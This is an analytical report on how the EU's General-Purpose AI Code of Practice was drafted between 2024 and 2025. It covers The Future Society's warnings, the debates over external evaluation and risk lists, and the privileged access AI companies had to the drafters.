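# The Future Society's warnings on the drafting of the EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

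## The Code of Practice and The Future Society's part in it

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document for companies that develop general-purpose AI (GPAI) models for the European Union (EU) market. A GPAI model, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many tasks and serve as the basis of many products. Companies can follow the Code to show that they meet their duties under the AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence. Thirteen independent experts wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025, with comments from about a thousand participants.

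The Future Society, a non-profit AI policy organisation, was among the contributors to the Code. During the drafting, the organisation and its staff warned that a few large AI companies had too much influence on the text. When the final version was published on 10 July 2025, the organisation objected that the Code left the main decisions about risk to those companies. Industry also complained, but that the Code was too restrictive.

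### What the AI Act requires

The AI Act, Regulation 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024, and its duties for general-purpose AI models began to apply a year later. These duties fall on the provider, the company that develops a model and places it on the EU market. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through Regulation 2026/1744, as the law firm Cuatrecasas reported in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), but the Code's drafters worked from the original text.

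Article 53 of the AI Act applies to every provider of a GPAI model. Providers must keep technical documentation, including how they trained and tested the model, and give it on request to the AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the GPAI rules. They must also give companies that build on the model enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. They must have a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content. Providers of free and open-source models are exempt from documenting the model for the AI Office and for companies that build on it, unless the model carries systemic risk.

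Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk that arises from the capabilities of the most advanced GPAI models. Under Article 51, a model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are arithmetic steps such as an addition or a multiplication. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations a second, would reach that total in about eleven and a half days. A provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing the threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model nevertheless poses no systemic risk, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing one.

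Article 55 adds duties for these models only. Providers must evaluate the model with state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it misbehave. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks at EU level, report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay, and protect the model and its physical infrastructure against attack.

The few lines of Article 55 do not settle who should do the testing or set a level at which a risk becomes too high. The first gap concerns external evaluation, in which evaluators independent of the company that made a model test its risks. The second concerns risk acceptance criteria, the levels of risk above which a provider says it will not release or keep offering a model. The Code's drafters had to decide how to address both gaps, and The Future Society later objected to their decisions.

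Article 56 is the legal basis for the Code. Under it, the AI Office must encourage and facilitate codes of practice that cover at least the duties in Articles 53 and 55. The AI Office may invite providers and national authorities "to participate" in drawing up a code, while civil society organisations, academics and other stakeholders "may support the process". The companies therefore had a legally recognised role in writing the rules they would later follow, though this doesn't establish how much influence they should have had.

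The European Parliament's research service (EPRS, 2025) quoted some of the experts involved as saying that nobody had previously turned legal rules into more detailed guidelines for GPAI. It also noted that providers, other businesses and civil society wanted different solutions from the Code. On the day the Act entered into force, Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024) raised questions about its enforceability and democratic legitimacy in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*.

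### What a provider gains by signing

Signing the Code is optional. The duties in the Act bind a provider either way, so the choice is about how to prove compliance.

Providers that have formally committed to the Code or one of its chapters, called signatories, may rely on it as evidence of compliance until the EU has a harmonised standard, which is a formal technical standard for the same duties. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) describes the Code as a tool to ease compliance while external bodies develop the standards. Under the Act, following a harmonised standard gives a provider a presumption of conformity with the duties it covers, but following a code of practice does not.

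According to the law firm William Fry, in *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, the Commission also promised to treat signatories that fall short at first as acting in good faith, and to support rather than penalise them. The firm says this grace period ended on 2 August 2025, which looks like a slip, because the duties only began to apply that day and the AI Office gained its power to enforce them a year later. Under Article 101, fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and the Commission must take commitments made under a code into account when it sets the amount.

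A provider that does not sign the Code must design its own method and persuade the Commission that it counts as "alternative adequate means of compliance". This may be tolerable for a company with a large legal department. William Fry nevertheless thought that the final text, though voluntary, had become close to a baseline for proving compliance.

The Act also allowed the Commission to set common rules itself if a code could not be finished by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office found it inadequate. Providers therefore had a reason to want a code, even one they disliked.

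### How the experts wrote it

On 30 July 2024, the AI Office invited applications from providers, companies that build on their models, industry associations, rightsholders, civil society organisations and academics. It checked who was eligible, and those it admitted formed the Plenary, the body of all participants. The Plenary held its first meeting online on 30 September 2024, with nearly 1,000 people present. By then, according to the European Commission's *Meet the Chairs leading the development of the first General-Purpose AI Code* (2024), the AI Office had also received almost 430 submissions to a public consultation.

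Participants worked in four groups, whose subjects the European Audiovisual Observatory lists as follows:

- transparency and copyright-related rules
- identification and assessment of systemic risk
- technical mitigation of systemic risk
- governance mitigation of systemic risk

Three of the four groups thus dealt with duties that apply only to the most advanced models.

The AI Office appointed 13 independent experts to lead the working groups, five as chairs (Nuria Oliver, Alexander Peukert, Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake) and eight as vice-chairs. These 13 people (the Chairs) wrote the Code. In each round, the Chairs published a draft, the working groups discussed it, and participants commented in the meetings or in writing, normally within two weeks. The Chairs then wrote the next version. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page adds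 that providers had separate workshops with the Chairs in each round, and that representatives of the member states followed the work through the AI Board, their joint body under the Act.

The 13 Chairs wrote the Code, and participants could comment. With so many commenters and so few writers, it is hard to trace any one organisation's effect on the wording, whether The Future Society's, Google's or OpenAI's.

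| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites applications to take part |
| 30 September 2024 | The Plenary opens |
| 14 November 2024 | The Chairs publish the first draft; the working groups discuss it from 18 to 21 November and the Plenary on 22 November |
| 19 December 2024 | The Chairs publish the second draft; the working groups meet in the week of 13 January 2025 |
| 11 March 2025 | The Chairs publish the third draft, with written comments due by 30 March |
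| 2 May 2025 | The deadline in Article 56 passes without a finished Code |
| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final text |
| 2 August 2025 | The GPAI duties begin to apply |
| 2 August 2026 | The AI Office can enforce the duties for new models |
| 2 August 2027 | The AI Office can enforce them for models that were on the market before August 2025 |

The Code was published almost ten weeks late, 23 days before providers' duties began. At the end of March 2025, the Commission still planned to release the final version from May onward. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) also notes that the process should have ended in May. The delay lengthened the last round of drafting, with four months between the third draft and the final text, compared with five weeks between the first and second drafts. The Future Society issued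 its warning about company influence during those four months.

### The Future Society

The Future Society works on both sides of the Atlantic. In its *Press Room* it calls itself independent and says its mission is "to align AI through better governance". It marked its tenth anniversary in 2024. It joined the EU's register of lobbyists in September 2018, and in September 2024 its entry still listed one Boston address for both its head office and its EU office.

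US tax filings in ProPublica's *Future Society Inc* show that The Future Society's revenue grew from $20,100 in 2016 to $469,326 in 2019, when two thirds of the money came from services it provided. By 2024, revenue had reached $3.4 million, and 95.8% of it came from contributions.

The donors matter here, because the organisation's central complaint concerns other people's money and influence. LobbyFacts' *The Future Society*, a copy of its entry in the EU register, names five major contributors for 2023:

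| Contributor | Amount in 2023 |
|---|---|
| DALHAP Investments Limited | €750,000 |
| Silicon Valley Community Foundation | €377,000 |
| Future of Life Institute | €365,000 |
| Laidir Foundation | €274,000 |
| Patrick J. McGovern Foundation | €155,000 |

Together they account for about €1.92 million of a declared budget of €1.99 million. None of them develops GPAI models. One of them, the Future of Life Institute, campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, so it is hardly neutral on how strict the rules should be. Companies are also among the sponsors of the Athens Roundtable, the organisation's annual event. Each sponsorship comes to about 1% of its budget, and together the sponsorships bring in 10 to 12.5% of yearly revenue.

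Nicolas Moës, an economist, is the organisation's Executive Director. According to the World Economic Forum's *Nicolas Moës*, he was active in the drafting of the AI Act and represents Belgium on the European standards committee for AI. The 2023 tax filing lists him as director of EU AI governance and co-founder Nicolas Miailhe as president. The 2024 filing lists Moës as Executive Director and Emily Gillett in the EU post. Yohann Ralle, who earlier helped run France's national AI strategy, has since become Director of European AI Governance, according to his OECD.AI profile, *Yohann Ralle*.

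Amin Oueslati, a Senior Associate in the European team, led The Future Society's contributions to the Code, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Amin Oueslati*. He also convened an alliance of civil society organisations from across Europe to press for a robust Code. His background is in auditing and model evaluation, and before that he was a consultant at McKinsey. In September 2024 The Future Society declared four people working part-time on EU AI governance, equivalent to two full-time posts.

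The Future Society did have some access to the Commission. Between October 2023 and June 2024 it had five meetings about the AI Act with members of European commissioners' private offices, including one in March 2024 on how the Commission should set up the AI Office. The register covers only meetings at this senior level, so it isn't enough to compare the organisation's access with that of the companies.

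It also had a settled view of GPAI before anyone began on the Code. In *Heavy is the Head that Wears the Crown* (2023), a blueprint by a team that included Moës and Frank Ryan, The Future Society set out how the AI Act, then still under negotiation, should treat these models. The blueprint separated GPAI models from the generative AI systems that companies build on them, and proposed three tiers:

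- generative AI systems, with more than 400 providers and the fewest requirements
- Type-I GPAI models, with about 14 providers and a larger set
- Type-II GPAI models, the cutting edge, with about 10 providers and the full set

Six companies appeared in both model tiers, so there were about 18 model providers in all. The tiers differed in the generality of their models' capabilities, which the organisation considered a fairly good predictor of risk. Because generality is hard to measure, the organisation suggested using the computing power used in training as a stand-in. Companies know that figure in advance because it drives their costs, and regulators could update the threshold until better measures were available.

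The final law resembles the blueprint in putting heavier duties on a small top class of models and in using training compute to presume which models belong there. It is hard to say how much the blueprint influenced the law, since the negotiators may not have drawn on it. But the resemblance does show that The Future Society did not object to the basic design of the GPAI rules. It wanted the strictest requirements to fall on about ten companies, and the Code would have to spell out those requirements.

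A week before the opening Plenary, The Future Society's register entry already listed the drafting process, "with working groups/plenaries", among the EU files the organisation was targeting. The entry did not name any of the four working groups.

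## What The Future Society asked for as the drafts changed, November 2024 to March 2025

The Future Society's most detailed public request during the drafting came from a staff member, Amin Oueslati, who wrote *Trust is Good, Assurance is Better* (2025) with Lisa Soder of Interface, the think tank that published it. The article appeared on 20 March 2025, nine days after the Chairs released the third draft, and called for the Code to make providers bring in outside evaluators before releasing a model. Later that month, The Future Society signed a joint letter, *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), about the risks that providers would have to assess.

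The article presents its two authors' views, and the letter has 16 signatories, with Toni Lorente signing for The Future Society, so neither is a position paper by the organisation. There is no known reply by The Future Society to the AI Office's first consultation, nor any known comments of its own on the individual drafts. The press list on its website goes back only to September 2025.

The Future Society may still have commented on the drafts. Participants sent comments on the first draft through a form on a dedicated platform, and on later drafts through a survey, so they could comment at length without publishing anything. Because comments could stay unpublished, it is hard to match a change in the text with a request from The Future Society.

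### Fewer commitments and no indicators

The Chairs planned the Code in three layers. *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) has 22 broad measures, with sub-measures that explain how to carry them out. The Chairs meant to add a third layer of key performance indicators (KPIs), which would show whether a company had done what it promised. In their schematic example, a model with capability X must have mitigations Y in place, guided by indicators Z. Many of the KPIs were still missing because, the Chairs said, they had lacked time.

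In *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), the Chairs called the top layer "commitments" and included some sample KPIs. They described the KPIs as preliminary, asked for comments, and expected the final Code to contain more detailed ones.

Three months later, the Chairs had changed their minds about KPIs. *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) contains none, and the Chairs told participants not to expect any in the final text. They wrote that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. They also removed the example with X, Y and Z from their drafting principles, but kept the principle that higher risks call for stricter measures.

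| | First draft | Second draft | Third draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items in the top layer | 22 | 21 | 18 |
| For all GPAI providers | 5 | 2 | 2 |
| For models with systemic risk | 17 | 19 | 16 |
| KPIs | planned | preliminary examples | none |

Readers can infer little from the falling number of commitments alone, because the Chairs merged some of them. Collecting evidence about risks, for example, was a separate commitment in the second draft and became part of risk analysis in the third. The Chairs said they wanted to streamline and simplify the Code, which seems a fair description of such mergers.

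The loss of the KPIs is harder to call a simplification. There is a respectable argument for dropping them, because bad indicators are the kind of metric the Chairs had warned against since the first draft, one that companies could satisfy without making their models safer. But an indicator also gives the AI Office a standard that exists before the company reports. Without one, more depends on how the company describes its own work and how critically an official reads it. The KPIs in the second draft were only samples, so the Chairs gave up a promised way of checking whether companies had met their duties rather than a settled duty.

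### Who would decide how much risk is too much

The Future Society later objected that, under the final Code, companies make the main risk decisions themselves. The Chairs had already given companies much of that role in November 2024.

Under the first draft, each signatory would sort its model's dangerous capabilities into tiers of severity, with at least one tier for risk that would be intolerable without safeguards. The company would then write down when it would stop developing a model or withdraw it, and when it could go ahead after all. A cost-benefit analysis could be enough to proceed. The Chairs asked participants what the tiers should be and whether a standard was emerging, so a common scale for all companies was still conceivable.

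Under the third draft, signatories would commit to keeping systemic risks "within acceptable levels" and to deciding for themselves whether a risk was acceptable. Hugging Face, which hosts openly released models, commented on the draft in *EU AI Act*. It welcomed the measure on risk acceptance criteria because it would make the process behind release decisions more transparent. Hugging Face had a point, but transparency alone does not stop a provider from setting its limit for acceptable risk too high.

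The Future Society has no known public statements from these months on risk thresholds, incident reporting or whistleblowers. The first draft proposed that companies report near-misses as well as serious incidents to the AI Office. It also proposed that they set up channels for whistleblowers and tell employees about an AI Office mailbox for complaints, once one existed.

The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that also signed the joint letter, said the whistleblower protections had been "seemingly stripped back" by the third draft and the safeguards as a whole much diluted since the first. Employees would still have had some protection after such a cut, because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to people who report breaches of the Act. The cut would have removed what the Chairs had proposed on top of the law.

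### External evaluation in the three drafts

Soder and Oueslati cared most about external evaluation, which they called arguably the most contentious measure of the whole process. Its history is more complicated than the general complaint about dilution suggests.

Under the first draft, signatories would ensure "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment". The Chairs named the AI Office and "appropriate third-party evaluators" as possible testers. After release, signatories would let independent researchers study the model, for instance by giving them access and promising not to retaliate against legitimate research.

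The duty was firm, but nobody had defined "sufficient", and the broader measure applied only "as appropriate", especially to the most severe risks. The Chairs also asked participants when outside testing might be "counterproductive or unnecessary" and how the Code should deal with a still-immature evaluation industry.

The Decoder's *EU AI Office proposes external testing for large-scale models* pointed out that the AI Act itself does not provide for external audits. Recital 114, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, mentions internal and independent external testing as alternatives, and companies used this to argue that outside testing should be voluntary. Softening the external testing measure would therefore take away something the Chairs had proposed without changing the duty in Article 55 to evaluate the model.

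The second draft gave the subject its own commitment, "External risk assessment". According to the Ada Lovelace Institute, companies could exempt themselves more easily under this draft than under the next one. Industry still objected to the time, computing power and access that companies would have to give evaluators.

In March 2025 the Chairs tightened one part of the measure. The Ada Lovelace Institute criticized the third draft but welcomed changes that "make it harder for providers to self-exclude from independent external assessment". The signatories of the joint letter objected that, under Measure II.11.1, the assessment would cover only the systemic risks that the provider itself had identified.

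| Draft | External evaluation | Room left to the company |
|---|---|---|
| First | "sufficient independent expert testing before deployment" | No definition of "sufficient"; the wider measure applies "as appropriate" |
| Second | A separate commitment, "External risk assessment" | Easier to claim an exemption than in the third draft |
| Third | Measure II.11.1, with narrower exemptions | Covers only risks that the company has identified |

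Suppose a company's model treats people with certain names worse across millions of conversations. The first draft listed large-scale discrimination as a systemic risk, so independent testers would have had a reason to look for it. The third draft would have made it harder for the company to avoid hiring testers, but they would have had no duty to examine discrimination if the company decided it was not a systemic risk of its model.

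The Chairs strengthened the duty to have an external evaluation but, through a change elsewhere in the Code, narrowed what the evaluation had to cover. Both changes were substantive. A company whose main risks were cyberattacks or biological weapons would have faced a stricter rule in March than in December.

### The case for outside testers

Soder and Oueslati began with conflicts of interest. They cited Enron, Wirecard and Boeing as evidence that companies under pressure to make a profit cannot be relied on to check themselves. They thought the problem was worse for GPAI models because testing methods are unsettled, which gives whoever tests a model great discretion. A company could choose tests its model is likely to pass.

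They also argued that GPAI models should not be exempt from third-party approval when products such as syringes and boilers need it. EU law requires outside assessments for medical devices and machinery, they wrote, and the Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires external scrutiny of the largest platforms every year.

The comparison is good, but the claim that the EU requires external assessments in "all safety-critical industries" is too strong. EU law lets manufacturers of many lower-risk devices and machines certify their own products. Platform audits take place while the service is running, so they are a precedent for outside scrutiny but not for testing before release. Medical devices are the better precedent for that.

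The rest of Soder and Oueslati's case was economic and addressed the fear that the rule would hold back European companies. They expected Europe to gain more from using the largest models in industry than from building them. A carmaker can require its suppliers to certify their parts, but a start-up that builds on a large company's model usually has to accept the terms it is offered and may have no independent information about how the model behaves. Mandatory testing would provide that information and put the cost on companies that already spend millions or billions on training.

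This is plausible, though the article has no figures for what an evaluation costs. It is less clear that smaller model providers would benefit overall. Soder and Oueslati argued that these companies can't hire every kind of specialist themselves and would benefit from a larger, cheaper market for evaluators. But the companies would have to pay for evaluations before that market had matured.

The article ended with three proposals.

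| Proposal | Who would have to act | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Third-party assessment by default, with an exemption only if a four-week search finds no qualified assessor | Providers, under the Code | Allows for the shortage of evaluators but gives new ones a reason to enter the market |
| Active oversight and an accreditation scheme for evaluators | The AI Office | Ensures competence and independence, and makes companies readier to share confidential information |
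| Grants, competitions and public funding, and possibly more government testing bodies | The AI Office and member states | Builds enough capacity to meet the demand |

The four-week rule was a practical answer to the Chairs' November question about an immature industry. It would make each company show that it had looked for an evaluator, rather than excuse companies because evaluators are scarce. A company that wanted to avoid testing could still reject every candidate as not "qualified" for four weeks and then claim the exemption. The accreditation scheme would make this much harder, because the AI Office would decide who was qualified.

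The Chairs could write only the first proposal into the Code as a duty, because the Code binds its signatories, not the AI Office or national governments. Accreditation and funding would have needed separate decisions. The article came out after the third draft, so the final version was the next text that could include the first proposal. That version did require independent assessments, according to ALLAI's *GPAI Code of Practice*, although the Dutch organisation still saw potential loopholes.

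### Two lists of risks

The change that caused the loudest protest in March 2025 concerned which risks a company must examine. In the first draft, signatories would treat six things as systemic risks:

- offensive cyber capabilities
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- loss of control over autonomous models
- the use of models to automate AI research
- large-scale persuasion and manipulation
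- large-scale illegal discrimination

Companies could add others, such as major accidents or mass surveillance.

The third draft split the risks into two lists. Companies had to assess the risks on the first list, which included loss of control. The Chairs moved large-scale illegal discrimination to the second list, which contained other risks "for potential consideration", so a company could consider it and then leave it out.

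This weakened a duty in the Code. However, the Chairs kept a clause under which providers remain responsible for assessing and mitigating systemic risks even where the Code contains no specific commitment. A company that ignored discrimination might therefore follow the Code and still break the law, but only if the AI Act counts discrimination as a systemic risk. The Chairs and their critics disagreed about whether it does.

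One of the Chairs' reasons, which CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes from the draft, was that these risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". Under the AI Act, for example, a company that uses AI to sort job applicants has its own duties, whoever made the underlying model. The other laws included the EU's data protection regulation and the DSA.

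The Centre for Democracy and Technology (CDT) replied that existing laws do not deal with the risks that come from the models themselves. *Civil society's urgent warning* added that bias can enter while a provider trains and fine-tunes a model. This seems right, because a company sorting job applicants can test its own product but usually can't inspect or change the training of the model underneath.

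The Chairs also wanted to make compliance easy, so they based the Code on safety frameworks that many companies already used. The signatories objected that only one of the frameworks the Chairs cited aimed to address human rights and child sexual abuse material meaningfully. They wrote that Meta's and Google's frameworks left out bias and discrimination altogether. If that is correct, basing the Code on these frameworks also carried their omissions into it.

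The legal argument is more evenly balanced. The AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of GPAI models. The Chairs took this to mean that the risk must arise from those capabilities, and discrimination doesn't obviously qualify, since a fairly weak model can discriminate too. But the same definition includes harm to fundamental rights, and Recital 110 lists harmful bias and discrimination among its examples. Recitals are not binding, but they show what the legislators had in mind, and this one supports the critics.

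The signatories also complained that the Chairs had downgraded child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent. This complaint was weaker, because the first draft had not listed either as a systemic risk. The Chairs had asked participants how the Code should treat them.

### What the letters added

The joint letter drew support from another letter, published on 25 March 2025, by people who had negotiated the AI Act. Its eight signatories included Brando Benifei, the European Parliament's lead negotiator, and Carme Artigas, who had represented the member states. They wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the Code.

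Their main concern was who has the right to decide what the law means. They argued that Parliament and the member states had agreed to require the largest providers to assess risks to fundamental rights and democracy, and that a voluntary code could not narrow that requirement. They accused the Chairs of confusing two questions: whether the systemic-risk rules apply to a model, and which risks its provider must then assess. A model's capabilities help to answer the first question, but once the rules apply, the provider must assess every systemic risk the model poses, including those that don't depend on unusual capabilities. They asked Virkkunen to reject the Code if it did not respect this.

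Soder and Oueslati did not mention the two lists. They mentioned citizens' rights as a reason for outside testing, but they wrote about who should check a model, while both letters were mainly about what companies must check it for. The Future Society supported the second complaint by signing the joint letter, so its concerns went beyond testing. Its signature does not show that it agreed with every argument in the letter.

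The two demands also depend on each other. The joint letter's signatories warned that outside assessors would be less useful if companies chose the risks, and that companies building on a model might not receive information about risks its provider had left out. If The Future Society had won only the four-week rule, independent testers would have worked from a list of questions written partly by the company they were testing. ALLAI reports that the final text dropped the language playing down fundamental rights and required providers to consider those rights when identifying risks.

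The signatories also offered an explanation for the third draft, saying they feared that the Chairs were "under huge pressure to minimise the Code to gain maximum sign up". They gave no evidence that particular companies were applying this pressure, but there was a clear incentive to win signatures, because a voluntary Code would have been of little use to the AI Office if the largest providers refused to sign it.

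## The warning about the influence of large AI companies, April to early July 2025

Comments on the third draft closed at the end of March 2025, and the Chairs then wrote the final text in private. The main dispute was now about what companies might get in return for signing. In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, published on 30 June, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) accused the European Commission of giving a few leading US companies "privileged access" to the final stage of the process.

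The article is the opinion of one Future Society staff member and one outsider. Amin Oueslati led The Future Society's contributions to the Code. Paul Nemitz is a visiting professor at the College of Europe in Bruges and retired in 2025 from the Commission, where he had been the director responsible for fundamental rights. The Future Society has no known statement of its own on company influence from these months. The closest is the joint letter it signed in March, whose signatories feared that the Chairs were under pressure to win signatures for the Code.

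### The argument of the article

Nemitz and Oueslati's argument has five steps:

1. The Commission held bilateral meetings with a few leading US companies and gave them exclusive access to the latest version of the text.
2. Some people in the EU had come to measure the Code's success by Big Tech signatures, because they wanted to look friendly to innovation and to calm relations with Washington.
3. Companies could therefore use the threat of not signing to get a weaker text.
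4. The Commission should not give in to their objections, because companies often call new rules unworkable and then comply with them.
5. The Commission did not need the signatures. It could adopt the Code without them, and a company that refused would still have to obey the AI Act and would be easier to sue in the United States.

They added that the companies themselves would probably gain from a strong Code. They wrote that an agreed standard of care would make the risks of GPAI models insurable, and that safer models would sell better in Europe, where a lack of trust holds back adoption.

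### Who could talk to the Chairs

Corporate Europe Observatory and its partner LobbyControl had already made a similar accusation at the end of April, with more evidence. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* draws on the two groups' interviews with insiders, some of them anonymous, and on confidential papers they obtained that Google and Microsoft had sent to EU member states. Both groups campaign against corporate lobbying and were unlikely to look for evidence in the companies' favour. But other sources confirm their central finding, that model providers had workshops with the Chairs that nobody else could attend.

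Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Apple, Amazon, OpenAI and Anthropic, made up nearly half of the reported invitees. European developers such as Mistral AI also took part, so the workshops favoured model developers, wherever they were based. About 350 other organisations had no access to the workshops.

| | Model providers | Civil society groups |
|---|---|---|
| Workshops with the Chairs | Several, starting before the first draft | One, after the third draft |
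| Discussion | Direct exchange with the Chairs in those workshops | Written questions in advance, which other participants could vote up; no way to unmute in meetings |
| Minutes of the provider workshops | Not needed by those who attended | Never received, despite a commitment to share them |

Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a freedom of expression group, told the investigators that at civil society's one workshop, the Chairs warned that only minor changes were still possible. Other participants complained that they had to apply for speaking slots before seeing the document under discussion. Nicole Pfister Fetz of the European Writers' Council asked for a full list of participants and never got one, so she wrote down the names on her screen and looked them up afterwards to find allies.

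The Commission rejected the accusation. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said in Kroet's *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice* that no one had received "structural favouring" and that everyone could engage "through the same channels". This is true of the working groups and written comments, but it's hard to reconcile with the Commission's own notices. A copy of one notice, theinternetofthings.eu's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice*, lists a provider workshop among the sources of the first draft.

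A better defence is that the unequal treatment was reasonable. The AI Act gives providers a more direct role in drafting a code than it gives civil society. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Commission included civil society without having to. In *EU Rules for General Purpose AI Model Developers Are Ready*, Laura Caroli and Risto Uuk (2025) called the provider workshops understandable, because providers would have to carry out the measures, but noted that civil society did not get the same treatment. Uuk is not a neutral source, because he works for the Future of Life Institute, which took part in the drafting and was one of The Future Society's largest donors in 2023. But in calling the workshops understandable, he and Caroli were conceding a point to defenders of the arrangement.

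The Chairs probably needed to talk to developers alone, because a company may be more willing to explain why a test is impractical when its critics and customers aren't listening. But that doesn't justify withholding the minutes, which the organisers could have edited to protect trade secrets, or waiting until after the third draft to hold a workshop for civil society.

Even with equal access, civil society groups would still have faced some disadvantages. According to Chatham House's *The EU’s new AI code of practice has its critics* (2025), some observers praised the process as inclusive but thought that its speed and technical difficulty kept people out. Many civil society groups had only one or two people to follow the whole process, so more workshops would have added to those people's workload.

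### The talks in June

The April investigation came too early to test Nemitz and Oueslati's claim about the last weeks of drafting, but the claim has some independent support. On 10 June, Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU executive pushes on with AI models code of practice* that bilateral discussions were under way and that leading AI companies were "being engaged to secure their support". STM, an association of academic publishers, gave a similar account in *EU AI Act’s Code of Practice and summary of training content*.

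Both also reported that the companies had not seen the copyright measures, which mattered greatly to them. This qualifies the claim of "exclusive access to the latest version of the text". The companies may have seen the safety chapter, or the Commission may have shown them more between 10 and 30 June. But the two reports establish only that private talks took place and that part of the text was still secret from all outsiders in early June.

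The talks also covered a grace period for signatories. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the EU's Voluntary AI Code Is Testing Industry and Regulators Alike*, the Commission proposed it in private meetings with providers and admitted this only after press reports. This is good evidence for the second step of the argument, because the future regulator was offering something of value in return for a signature. According to Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*, an AI Office official had already stressed the importance of companies signing in May.

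The campaign groups also objected to the consultants who helped the AI Office run the process. Wavestone, the lead contractor, had a contract with Microsoft to promote its Copilot assistant among French companies and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera, another contractor, belongs to Accenture, which sells services with several model providers. The third contractor, the think tank CEPS, had large technology companies among its paying members. In June the groups announced a complaint to the European Ombudsman (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

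The consultants collected questions and reviewed or summarised written comments, so they could have affected what the Chairs noticed. The investigators did not show that the consultants had slanted anything. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the investigators consulted, said that such ties are not automatically a conflict of interest, though he considered them politically problematic.

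### Did the companies change the text?

The strongest evidence of influence concerns discrimination. According to the investigators, the second draft already had a weaker, optional category of "additional risks for consideration". Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask for large-scale illegal discrimination to be put in that category, and the Chairs put it there in the third draft.

The identical wording shows that the two companies coordinated or copied from a common source, such as a trade association's paper, but it doesn't show why the Chairs agreed. The Chairs had their own legal reason, based on the Act's definition of systemic risk, and might have reached the same result without any lobbying. They might also have found that reason more attractive because two of the most important potential signatories wanted the same result.

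Other requests help to put this one in proportion. *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, an industry paper in the German parliament's lobby register, does not mention discrimination, but its language on copyright closely resembles what the investigators quoted from Google and Microsoft. The paper also contains detailed objections to the safety measures. Four of the industry's requests can be compared with the third draft:

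| Request about the second draft | What the Chairs did in the third |
|---|---|
| Make large-scale illegal discrimination optional | Moved it to the optional list |
| Cut back the duty to check the copyright status of other people's datasets | Asked for "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information" |
| Streamline the performance indicators | Removed them |
| Accept various kinds of outside testing after release instead of giving evaluators extensive access on request | Kept external assessment and made exemptions harder to claim |

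The companies got much of what they wanted on the first three points but lost ground on the fourth, which Oueslati had written about in March. Four requests are too few to measure the companies' influence, but the results show that the Chairs did not give them everything they asked for.

Politics is another possible cause. In February 2025, a week after criticism from Meta and Google, Commission Vice-President Henna Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". In April, the US government's mission to the EU sent the Commission a letter opposing the Code, too late to affect the third draft but in time for the final one. The companies may have encouraged both the promise and the letter, but the Commission had already decided to cut regulation and would have been inclined to shorten the Code anyway.

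The case that access was unequal is strong, but without minutes of the provider workshops or notes in which the Chairs explained each change, the case that access caused particular changes is circumstantial. Later statements by other groups add little evidence. EDRi's *Open Joint Letter against the Delaying and Reopening of the AI Act* (2025) said that civil society had long criticised the Code as "heavily influenced by industry", but it cited criticism by Corporate Europe Observatory among others. Oleart and Flores Moleón (2026), in *How Brussels reproduces Silicon Valley technosolutionism*, examined the Code as part of a wider study of EU policy and argued that technology companies have a growing role in carrying out the rules that govern them. This criticism concerns the whole arrangement and would apply even if no company had changed the Code's text.

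### The companies' objections

Google, by contrast, complained in a private meeting with the Commission in January 2025 that model developers were "heavily outweighed by other stakeholders". Another lobby paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, complains that "members of civil society" led the working groups. Providers were outnumbered. If 15 companies were nearly half of those invited to the provider workshops, then only a little over 30 of the almost 400 approved organisations were providers. But providers had their own meetings with the people writing the text, so headcount is a poor measure of their influence.

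The more serious, legal objection came from the technology industry association CCIA, which argued in Disruptive Competition Project's *How to Finalise the GPAI Code* that the third draft went beyond the AI Act. Its examples included mandatory external assessments, which it said legislators had explicitly rejected when negotiating the Act, and duties that would apply to models still in development, many of which would never reach the market. If signing meant accepting duties beyond the law, signatories would be worse off than companies that did not sign.

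CCIA had a point about external assessment, which the Act does not require. But a code that only repeated the Act would not have helped anyone comply, so the drafters had to add detail. The main disagreement was over how much they could add before the code became new legislation instead of a compliance tool. On 10 July, CCIA Europe's *AI Act* (2025) still called the final text's measures on external evaluation disproportionate.

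The companies also had practical complaints. The industry paper on the second draft objected to a requirement to spend a set percentage of engineering hours on some safety work, because this could discourage companies from automating that work. It also objected to reporting every six months even when a model's risks had not changed. These objections were sensible, and a regulator who ignored them to avoid looking weak would have produced a worse Code.

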